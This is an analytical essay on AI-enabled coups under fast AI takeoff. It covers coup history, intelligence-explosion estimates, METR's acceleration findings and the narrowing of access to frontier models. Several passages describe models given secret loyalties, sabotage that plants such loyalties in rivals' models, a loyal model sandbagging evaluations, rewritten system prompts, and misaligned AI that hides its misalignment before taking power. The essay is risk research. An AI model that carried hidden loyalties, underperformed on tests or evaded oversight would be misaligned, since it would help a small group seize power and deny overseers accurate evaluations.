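# AI-enabled coups as a research priority under fast AI takeoff

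## What an AI-enabled coup is and where the research began

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize state power illegitimately. In the past, people who seized power needed soldiers to hold the capital, officials to run the government and workers to keep doing their jobs. The worry is that sufficiently capable AI systems could fill those roles, so that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could take over a country with very little human help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) gave the fullest early statement of this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

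Much of the interest in AI-enabled coups comes from people who also study *takeoff*, the transition from AI that roughly matches human experts to AI that far exceeds them. A fast takeoff lasts from months to a few years. The two subjects are connected through *frontier developers*, the organisations that build the most capable AI systems. In a fast takeoff, a developer that is slightly ahead may soon be far ahead. Whether this makes coups a research priority depends first on what coups have required until now and which of those requirements AI could remove.

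### Military coups, executive coups and backsliding

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson divides coups into two main types. In a military coup, senior officers send units to take important buildings, threaten anyone likely to resist, and announce on the radio that they now govern. The change is sudden and plainly illegal. In an executive coup (also called a *self-coup* or *autogolpe*), a leader who already holds office lawfully packs the courts, the legislature and other checks with loyalists and changes the law to give the executive more power, until no effective check remains.

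*Backsliding* is the gradual removal of checks on a leader's power from within the political system. If nobody stops it, it ends in an executive coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades from the mid-twentieth century. By 2020 most observers regarded it as authoritarian, though nobody can identify the day the coup took place.

That vagueness affects how coups are counted. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) count an event as a coup attempt only if soldiers or other elites inside the state try, openly and illegally, to remove the chief executive. The attempt succeeds if they hold power for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The historical totals therefore exclude self-coups (52 were removed from the candidate list) and would exclude a coup by a company executive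 with no post in the state, which is one of the cases that most concerns AI researchers.

### Why seizing power has taken cooperation

Even dictators depend on others. Soldiers have to follow orders, civil servants have to carry out policy, and a workforce has to produce something to tax. Davidson and colleagues, citing the political scientist Milan Svolik, note that an autocrat needs the support of key groups, such as the army, to put policies into effect. All of these people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In October 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. The next official in line did dismiss him, so refusal guarantees little, but it made the order public and politically damaging. According to Powell and Thyne, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed in a 1962 coup attempt because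 he could not win support throughout the military.

Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* offers an explanation of when soldiers go along with a coup, which Davidson finds fairly compelling. Almost nobody in an army wants to fight fellow soldiers, so most officers try to end up on the winning side of a coup attempt. Each officer's best choice therefore depends on what they expect the others to do, and more than one outcome is stable. If everyone expects the army to stand by the government, anyone who moves against it expects to be arrested, and would be, even if the army dislikes the government. Resistance looks just as hopeless when everyone expects the coup to win, so officers go along and it succeeds.

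So a plotter's task is to change what soldiers expect of one another. This is why coup leaders try to seize the radio station and broadcast claims modest enough to believe. Another tactic Davidson takes from Singh is to call the top commanders together, tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed, and wait. If no one objects, each commander leaves thinking the others support the coup. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* opens with a quotation making a similar point, that plotters who can coordinate widely beforehand don't need to move any troops and can just announce that they are in power.

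Singh's account also explains how a minority of an army can win. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, objected that two thirds of an army ought to beat one third. Davidson agreed, provided the two thirds know they are on the same side. If they don't, a tenth of the army may be enough, as long as it storms the right buildings and silences the right commanders, because the remaining officers cannot safely ask each other what they think.

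Davidson and colleagues give three examples of coups by very small forces, citing Erica De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon, 60 removed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. The Gabon coup began on 17 February 1964, according to both BlackPast's *Léon M’ba (1902-1967)* and the University of Central Arkansas' *Gabon (1960-present)*, not in 1963 as Davidson and colleagues write. They also call it a success, but French troops flew in the next day and took the rebels' camp on 19 February after five hours of fighting. M'ba was president again on the 20th, according to *Gabon Coup Reversed* (1964), a news digest from that month, so the coup failed by Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule.

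The Gabonese coup still fits Singh's account rather well. A force of 150 was enough to make the president resign and to set up a provisional government. The plotters were then defeated by a foreign army, which had no reason to care what Gabonese officers expected of each other. The armies in these examples were also small, so the headcounts do not carry over to a country like the United States, though the share of the force might. In Ghana in 1966, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000, or one in twenty, brought down Kwame Nkrumah.

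Plotters still need cooperation after they seize power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that met such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The soldiers belonged to the society they were trying to rule, and the country could not function well while so many people refused to cooperate. AI labour would weaken this constraint even without armed robots, because a regime that can replace the people who strike has less need to win them back.

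### How often coups have succeeded

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets and removed the plots, rumours, rebellions and mutinies that other scholars had included with coups. They counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, almost half, succeeded. More than two thirds of the attempts were in Africa and the Americas, and 12 (2.6%) were in Europe. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and have become less common since, but they still occur. The dataset, which Powell and Thyne still update, has a provisional entry for an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

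Successful coups have been rare in mature democracies and cluster in states that combine elements of democracy and autocracy. Davidson and colleagues argue that mature democracies have been safe because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. If that is right, a state that replaces soldiers with machines loses this protection unless someone builds an equivalent into the machines. The historical record would then no longer be a good reason to discount the risk in mature democracies such as the United States, where several of the leading frontier developers are. I find no flaw in the logic, but it only justifies setting aside the old base rate and does not supply a new one.

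Davidson thinks mature democracies look much less secure against executive coups, and points to Hungary as well as Venezuela. A leader who relies on democratic backsliding never has to ask the army to break the law at one decisive moment, and each step can look like ordinary politics.

### The April 2025 report

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published their report through Forethought, an organisation that researches the strategic questions advanced AI raises. Davidson, who previously worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute, lists AI-enabled coups and takeoff speeds as the two main themes of his recent work.

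The report concerns AI much more capable than any that existed when it was published. Davidson and colleagues assume systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can also control robots capable of replacing soldiers and manual workers. They also assume that these systems use no more computation than a human brain. In April 2025 they thought such AI might plausibly arrive within five or ten years, but noted broad disagreement among experts.

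The assumption about computation determines how many copies a developer could run. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have about $10^{23}$ operations per second available by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. Dividing the first figure by the other two gives between one million and ten billion copies. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for an average American worker, so the copies would equal roughly 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people do research and development worldwide, so the company would have between a quarter of the world's present research effort and 2,500 times that effort. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end. Even the lower end would be formidable if one person could direct all of it at a single field such as weapons design, where far fewer than 20 million people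 work.

They name three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty:** leaders could staff an army or a government with AI systems that openly obey one person or a small group above law and institution.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone, most likely an executive at a frontier developer, could give AI systems an undisclosed disposition to advance that person's interests.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people could be the only ones able to use the AI systems with the strongest coup-enabling capabilities, chiefly weapons development, cyber offence, strategy and persuasion.

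Davidson and colleagues explain how a coup could work, but make no claim about how many people in powerful positions would want to seize a state. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the person starts out wanting much less than that. Using their account to forecast a coup would require a separate argument about motive.

They also leave out three routes they considered, without saying how plausible they find them. In one, an AI company with a monopoly keeps growing faster than the rest of the country until it controls most of the country's resources. It might never break a law, so "coup" is an awkward word for the result. In another, someone with exclusive access to extremely persuasive AI talks people into handing over the government. In the last, a person releases the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of a power-seeking AI system, which then seizes power and hands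 it to that person.

### Why solving alignment would not be enough

*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend it to have. Until recently, most writing about catastrophic risk from AI concentrated on what happens if this work fails and AI systems take power for themselves. Davidson sets that threat beside the threat of a coup in three steps:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
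|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI takes power for itself | The AI takes power for the group |

Successful alignment would prevent an AI takeover, because the AI would no longer seek power for itself, but it would not prevent people from using AI to stage a coup. Plotters would want a system that reliably pursues the goals of whoever directs it. Developers state how a model should behave in a document called a *model spec*, and then train the model to follow it. Technical alignment concerns whether that training works. It does not determine who writes the spec or whose orders take priority under it.

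Failing to align AI systems does not reliably prevent a coup either. If the systems are misaligned but hide it, a leader might trust them and launch a coup, which could hold for a while before the systems took power for themselves. Davidson and colleagues argue that only obvious misalignment makes a coup less likely, since few people would attempt one with systems that visibly disobey.

The parallel is useful partly because many defences work against both threats, such as investigating whether a model has hidden objectives and guarding against insiders who might tamper with training. But the middle row of the table requires different evidence for each threat. Whether AI systems will be misaligned is largely a question about training methods, while the risk that a small group will control them and use them to take over a state depends on institutions and ambition. The record of 457 attempts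 is at least evidence that people try to take over states.

### Power concentration among the "grand challenges"

A month before the coup report, Forethought published a broader agenda, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In it, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that human institutions would not speed up to match. They illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual pace. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

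MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term *grand challenges* for the developments whose handling would most affect the value of present and future life. These include AI takeover, new weapons of mass destruction, the moral status of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, and what they call power-concentrating mechanisms. In that last category they describe automated armies and bureaucracies loyal to a dictator, and military power grabs by insiders, hackers or a company that builds its own force. These are close to the routes that Davidson and colleagues worked out in detail a month later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also include economic concentration and first-mover advantages, which are close to a scenario that Davidson and colleagues set aside, in which a company outgrows its state.

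MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some challenges will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, work only if people prepare them early. They are mainly arguing against the view that everything depends on alignment, because humanity loses control if it fails and aligned AI solves the remaining problems if it succeeds. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that even powerful leaders have a reason to want safeguards against coups while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, but that this reason weakens once one of them can see that they have the opportunity.

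The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has since taken up the broader problem in *Extreme power concentration*, ranking it among the most pressing in the world. It argues that power could become concentrated through economic forces or the erosion of people's ability to understand events, as well as through outright power grabs. It estimates that a few dozen people are working to reduce the risk, not all of them full-time. It advises most readers to bear the problem in mind rather than work on it directly for now, because badly executed plans at this early stage could backfire.

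## How a fast takeoff turns a short lead into a large advantage

A frontier developer that is three months ahead today has a slightly better product, and its rivals usually match it soon. People who expect a fast takeoff think that once AI systems do most AI research, progress could be so fast that a three-month lead would equal years of progress at today's pace. This could put a state at risk only if AI greatly speeds up its own development and the leading developer keeps its advantage long enough to use it.

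### How AI could speed up its own development

Developers improve their models by using more chips and by writing better software, which includes training algorithms, training data and the tools that let a model work as an agent. Software can improve through research alone and run on chips the developer already owns, while new chips have to be made in factories. Much of the debate therefore concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI accelerates AI progress by improving AI software, without needing more chips.

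In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. The loop doesn't necessarily accelerate, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Each further gain then takes more work than the last, and the additional labour may only just keep up.

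Daniel Eth and Davidson summarize this contest with one number, $r$, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Software counts as doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work. $r$ is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if $r > 1$.

To see why, let $S$ be the level of software and $E$ all the research effort spent so far. By the definition of $r$, $S$ grows in proportion to $E^r$. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good lets those chips do twice as much research each month, so the rate at which effort accumulates is proportional to $S$:

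$$\frac{dE}{dt} \propto S \propto E^{r}$$

Each doubling of software therefore takes $2^{(1-r)/r}$ times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If $r = 2$, the second takes about 2.1 months and the third 1.5. If $r = 1$, every doubling takes three months, which is ordinary exponential growth. If $r = 0.5$, the second takes six months and the third a year, so progress soon slows even though AI is doing all the work.

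Taken literally, the case with $r = 2$ gives infinitely many doublings in a little over ten months. That can't happen, because there is some limit to how much a given chip can do, and $r$ has to fall below 1 as software approaches that limit. So the condition only determines whether progress accelerates at the start, and how far progress goes depends on how much room for improvement is left.

Eth and Davidson concluded from past rates of algorithmic progress that $r$ could well be above 1. But developers were also adding chips very quickly in the years the data cover, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from research effort alone.

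The size of the initial push depends on how much labour automation adds. Davidson and colleagues estimate one million to ten billion human-equivalent copies. They start from a forecast that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2030, each capable of $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second and running at 40% of capacity. That comes to $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations per second, which they round up to $10^{23}$. The whole ten-thousandfold range comes from uncertainty about how much computation the brain uses. They favour the upper end partly because recent AI progress makes the lower estimates of the brain's computation look more plausible to them, and partly because they expect AI researchers to find ways to run models with even less computation.

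A developer could also run fewer copies of a system at a higher speed. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops would get through 30 eight-hour days of thinking in one day, but the same chips could run only a tenth as many copies as they could at human speed. This would be worthwhile for work that must be done in sequence, where extra researchers would mostly be waiting for others to finish.

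The headcount assumes that every chip is running a copy, but the developer would also need chips for experiments, training and paying customers. If it used a tenth of its chips to run AI researchers, the range would be 100,000 to one billion. Even the bottom of that range is far more than the few thousand people a frontier developer employs, so labour would probably no longer be the main limit on research, though chips might be.

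### From months of lead to years of progress

Measure capability in years of progress at the pace that held before automation. Then, while the pace is steady:

$$\text{capability lead} = \text{calendar lead} \times \text{speed-up}$$

Davidson and colleagues gave a 40% chance that software improvements alone would deliver three years of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, a ninefold speed-up. If that happened, a rival four months behind would reach full automation just as the leader finished those four months, and would be three years behind in capability. OpenAI released ChatGPT roughly three years after GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic for a page.

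The 40% came from work that Davidson had not yet published. He and Tom Houlden released the full analysis later in 2025 as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting more than ten years of progress into the same time.

These odds cover a longer window than the earlier 40%, which greatly affects the size of the lead. Three years of progress in twelve months is a threefold speed-up on average, so a four-month lead would be worth one year of progress. At ten years in twelve months, the same lead would be worth 40 months. So the outcome Davidson and Houlden consider probable guarantees only a much smaller advantage than the 2025 example, although the advantage could be larger for a while if most of the progress came in a few months.

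Their forecast combines guesses about the initial speed-up, about $r$ and about how far software is from its limits. The last guess is the shakiest. Davidson asked various people how much more efficient than the brain software could become, then had others review the answers. In the discussion under the paper, he accepted that the uncertainty about these limits was much wider than his simulation allowed, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

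There is a further problem with the ninefold example, which is that the follower also gets to have a takeoff. Suppose it goes through exactly the same burst four months later, and suppose the leader levels off at the end of its own burst. Progress below is in months at the old pace, counted from full automation, and spread evenly over each burst:

| Months since the leader automated research | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
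|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | −2 | 20 |
| 4 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

By month eight the follower has caught up. The leader was more than 18 months ahead for only a little over four months. Soldiers can carry out a coup in days, but four months might not be enough for a developer that first had to design weapons, have them built and deploy them.

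The result changes if the leader keeps making progress after month four. If it returned to its old pace, it would be four months ahead at month eight, as it was at the start. If it continued at nine times that pace, it would still be three years ahead, and if its pace doubled again, it would be six years ahead. A large capability lead therefore lasts only while the leader's progress stays fast, unless the leader uses the lead to gain an advantage that rivals cannot match by waiting.

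Davidson and colleagues list several ways the leader could extend its lead. It could buy more chips, perhaps designed by its own AI systems. It could lobby for restrictions on its competitors, which would be easier to justify on national security grounds during a war or a cold war. It could also hack its rivals to ruin their training runs or make their models secretly loyal to it. They think such attacks would be risky, and more likely if the government supported them or if nobody could trace them. A government that merged all frontier work into one project could create a lead of many years without sabotage.

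Most of these routes restore some of the dependence on other people that AI was supposed to remove. Chipmakers have to fill the orders, and officials have to agree to the restrictions. Sabotage is the exception, since AI systems could do it without much outside help. Cyber offence therefore looks like one of the most important capabilities a leader might gain in a four-month window if the aim is to make the window longer.

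### The speed-up in 2026

When Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote their report, the ninefold figure was a forecast about a process that had barely begun. There are now measurements of its early stages.

The evaluation organisation METR tracks models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and about every 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

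The gains are strongest on tasks such as coding, where a program can check the answers. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment, as Newsroom America also reports. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and so train models by trial and error. Full automation of AI research would include choosing research directions, which is much harder to check.

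A longer time horizon doesn't directly show that research is going faster. To find out whether it is, METR sent staff to Anthropic, a leading AI developer, from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

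Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) measures the pace of improvement mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

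The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of Anthropic's measured acceleration isn't real. Anyone who uses the twofold figure to calculate a lead should probably consider 1.4 too.

Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR was free to publish its conclusion that it had observed none that would stop the acceleration. He also points out that the estimated speed-up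 rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when recent internal models were included, while someone looking only at public releases could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

The result was higher than some well-informed people expected. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz also cites the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that its model Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If Todd is right, month zero in the table above is about a year away.

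Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

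Whether it compounds is the question that $r$ was meant to answer, and a twofold speed-up on its own doesn't settle it. Research could run at twice the old pace indefinitely, because AI had added a fixed amount of help, without ever accelerating again. To learn about $r$, one has to ask which stage of the loop turned out stronger than expected. Davidson went through the stages in November:

- **Capability to labour:** a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large rise in useful research labour, so he now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed.
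- **Labour to total effort:** additional labour has helped without running into a shortage of chips so far. He made a smaller update here, because the shortage could still come.
- **Effort to capability:** some of the recent progress came from improvements that were easier to find than expected, particularly in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). He thinks this stage is a little stronger than he had believed.

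Davidson now expects full automation of research sooner than he did before. He also thinks an intelligence explosion afterward is somewhat more likely, but that it could still go either way. His reading of the evidence seems right, because METR has measured the pace of research with people still involved, while the 2025 example concerns research after full automation.

Davidson also thinks that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster, even if progress didn't accelerate further. A four-month lead would then be worth eight to twelve months of progress at the earlier pace. That advantage could matter a great deal in cyber offence, but it is much smaller than the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

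### Chips, waiting time and imitation

The calculation with $r$ assumed that doubling the research labour doubles the amount of research done. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and if the number of chips stays fixed, a larger workforce may spend much of its time waiting for them.

Suppose doubling labour, with chips fixed, multiplies total effort by $2^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The condition for acceleration becomes $\alpha r > 1$. If $\alpha$ is one half, doubling labour adds only 41% to total effort, and $r$ has to exceed 2. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, no realistic value of $r$ is enough.

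Some economists have defended views close to that last case, but Davidson argues that the METR assessment rules those views out. Research labour at Anthropic has grown faster than before and the supply of chips has not. On a strict bottleneck view, the additional labour should have made little difference, but progress roughly doubled. The argument is good if AI labour caused most of the speed-up, which is METR's guess but which it could not measure directly.

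It doesn't rule out a later bottleneck, which Davidson always considered the more plausible kind. The first few doublings of labour may relieve a shortage of people. By the tenth doubling, around a thousand times as many researchers would be sharing the same chips, and $\alpha$ could be much lower than it is today.

Better software partly offsets this, since it also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. How much that helps depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Davidson raises the possibility that the value of many important algorithms is only apparent in very large training runs. If so, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would have trouble discovering them, however clever its AI researchers were. He counts METR's failure to find any looming bottleneck as evidence against this possibility, though Anthropic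 redacted the supporting analysis.

Human work can be a bottleneck too. METR's Thomas Kwa has analysed what the growth in Anthropic's code output implies about research speed, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and the other half on work that each piece of code strictly requires, such as choosing what to try. Then even instant coding could only double their output. A bigger increase would mean either that additional code can partly replace the other work, or that much of the new code has little value. We can't tell which from the number of lines of code, so METR's measure of model capabilities is a better guide to the speed-up.

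Some steps also take a fixed amount of time no matter how many researchers there are. Training a large model from scratch, for example, takes months. If a fraction $f$ of the old timetable cannot be shortened, the speed-up cannot exceed $1/f$, even if everything else becomes instant. A ninefold speed-up is therefore possible only if less than about 11% of the old timetable is fixed.

Eth and Davidson take this objection seriously but think there are ways around it. A developer that finds an algorithm three times as efficient can use it to train an equally good model in a third of the time, though it can't then use the same gain to make the model more capable. It can also improve an existing model with further training or better tools instead of starting again. Fixed delays look more likely to cap the speed-up than to prevent one, and a cap of three or four would rule out the 2025 example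 but still allow a fairly fast takeoff.

The remaining objection is that rivals might copy the leader faster than the table allows. According to Davidson and colleagues, each year the cost of developing a frontier model has been rising 2.5-fold, while the computing power needed to reach any fixed level of performance has been falling threefold. Groups with less money can therefore often match a frontier model one to two years later. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, came close to the frontier with its R1 model using relatively little computing power. In Epoch AI's data, only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since.

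Imitation of this kind only protects rivals if it speeds up along with everything else. If progress becomes nine times faster, a follower that still needs four months to copy the leader is behind by 36 months of progress at the old pace. Ideas now travel between companies at human speed, through routes such as papers, people changing jobs and engineers studying a competitor's released model. If AI systems made the discoveries and the leader kept its best model to itself, some of those routes would close. Theft is faster. A rival that stole the model's weights within a week of each advance would be behind by at most nine weeks of progress at the old pace, provided it had enough chips to run them. Strong security against theft is desirable for many reasons, but it would also make a leader's advantage last longer.

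In June, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other on the relevant trends for the last couple of years. If the lead is three months, it would equal about six months of progress at the old rate under the twofold pace METR measured, and 27 months under a ninefold pace. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a lead of that length, around the time AI matches human researchers, would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. The police and the armed forces might then have to rely on that company's AI to defend against that same AI.

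## How access to the strongest systems could narrow to a few people

A company with a large capability lead still employs thousands of people. If all of them can use its best AI systems, an executive planning a coup has to worry that colleagues might use those systems to discover the plan. Davidson and colleagues expect access to become exclusive because there will be fewer frontier developers and, within those that remain, fewer people who can use the best systems. They accept that if everyone had the same AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, since other groups could keep it in check.

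### Fewer developers at the frontier

The most familiar reason to expect fewer developers is the rising cost of training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. If costs kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the largest run at the start of 2030 would cost about $16 billion. Serving a trained model to one more customer costs very little by comparison. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes estimates of $40 million for training GPT-4 and a few cents for answering a query. An industry with high upfront costs and low costs per customer tends towards a *natural monopoly*, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could.

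A price of $16 billion would exclude most companies, but not the largest technology firms or a rich government, so rising costs seem to lead to a handful of developers rather than one. Narrowing the field to one would probably take either a fast takeoff, in which the first developer to automate its research leaves the others years behind, or a government decision. A government might merge the frontier projects to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states, or to pool chips. A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Davidson and colleagues think a single project would be considerably more dangerous than several, because nobody outside it would have the expertise to audit its models, and the army and civil service would depend on one supplier.

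They also concede that the number of developers might rise. Developers who have fallen behind can copy frontier models fairly cheaply after a year or two, thieves can steal the weights, and growing profits attract new companies. But they consider these trends weaker overall than the ones reducing the number of developers.

The number of leading AI companies has hardly changed since April 2025, when only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. *Claude Mythos 5.2* still compares Anthropic's newest model only with models from OpenAI and Google.

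Besides these three companies' systems, there are now many *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. The strongest are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months. Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the White House's framework for frontier AI does not cover open models, such as China's Kimi K3 and Qwen. The framework therefore does nothing to slow their spread.

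This makes it hard for anyone to monopolise AI of roughly today's ability. It is less of an obstacle to a developer with far more chips than its rivals, because a group that can run a thousand copies of an open model would struggle to compete with a company running a million copies of a better one. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects significant capability gaps and deployment delays even without a massive intelligence explosion, and that rich people will have much more computing power to turn into AI labour. Her argument therefore needs a much smaller speed-up than the ninefold example does.

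### Fewer people inside the leading developer

Before releasing a model, a developer normally trains it to refuse dangerous requests. A *helpful-only model* is instead trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. Researchers have good reasons to want such models. For example, they can't easily measure a model's knowledge of hacking if it refuses to answer. Davidson and colleagues quote OpenAI describing research models it trains not to refuse, even when the answer would be unsafe.

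For someone plotting a coup, the absence of refusals could matter more than a modest difference in skill. A released model may be excellent at strategy, but it should refuse to help overthrow a government, and the company's monitoring might flag the request. A helpful-only version of the same model would comply. The number of people who can use a helpful-only model unmonitored is therefore a better measure of exclusive access than the number who can use any version.

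Employees may also be able to rewrite the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee with this power could instruct the system always to act in the employee's own interest. They cite a related case from 2025, when the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok 3 had many outside users, and far fewer people would be able to notice an odd instruction in an internal system.

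Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to give fewer employees access to their models as the models become more dangerous. A company whose model can design weapons or break into well-defended networks would have reason to keep it from most of its staff. The chief executive might be exempt, and could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use by arguing that it saves time or reduces legal liability. Heads of state and military leaders could demand the same access by citing national security. Davidson and colleagues doubt that employees could do much to stop them.

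Senior people also influence who gets the chips, and a model usually answers better when it can use more computation per answer. OpenAI's o1 improved its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80% this way. Two people with access to the same model can therefore have very unequal capabilities.

Developers currently have a strong commercial reason to keep internal access wide. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic described its Claude Mythos model as "widely used internally" late in its development, and that Anthropic staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. A company that locked most of its researchers out would lose those gains. But once AI systems do nearly all the research, the company would lose little by locking researchers out or dismissing them. This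 part of the argument therefore depends heavily on full automation of research, which could come by the end of 2027 on Todd's extrapolation.

A few executives directing an automated research programme could also hide how good their systems had become. They would have few human colleagues who could leak this, and Davidson and colleagues suggest they could instruct a loyal model to do badly on tests.

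### What outsiders can learn about unreleased systems

Stix and colleagues define *internal deployment* as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They argue that the most advanced systems will be available inside their developers first, and that some may never be released. A developer might earn more by having its best system do AI research than by selling access to it, and selling access would also help competitors. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The company Safe Superintelligence says it will have one product, a safe superintelligence, which implies keeping every earlier system to itself.

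Outsiders learn about a released model from its users, from researchers who test it and from competitors who study it, but they have none of these sources for an unreleased model, as Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Stix and colleagues add that a software intelligence explosion wouldn't need the large hardware purchases that have so far alerted outsiders to progress. In their main coup scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next model. They may start with legitimate aims and only gradually start seeking power for themselves. Unlike ordinary corporate abuse, this might not require subordinates or leave a paper trail. Stix and colleagues say their account of how companies treat internal systems is partly speculative because so little information is public.

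In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues could still write that no rule required developers to disclose what their internally deployed models could do. Lawmakers have since filled some of the gap. Under California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, a large developer must explain how it assesses and reduces risks before it releases a frontier model or uses one extensively inside the company, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. Kwon and Casper compared this law with New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, and with the EU's rules:

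| Rules | What developers must report about internal use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
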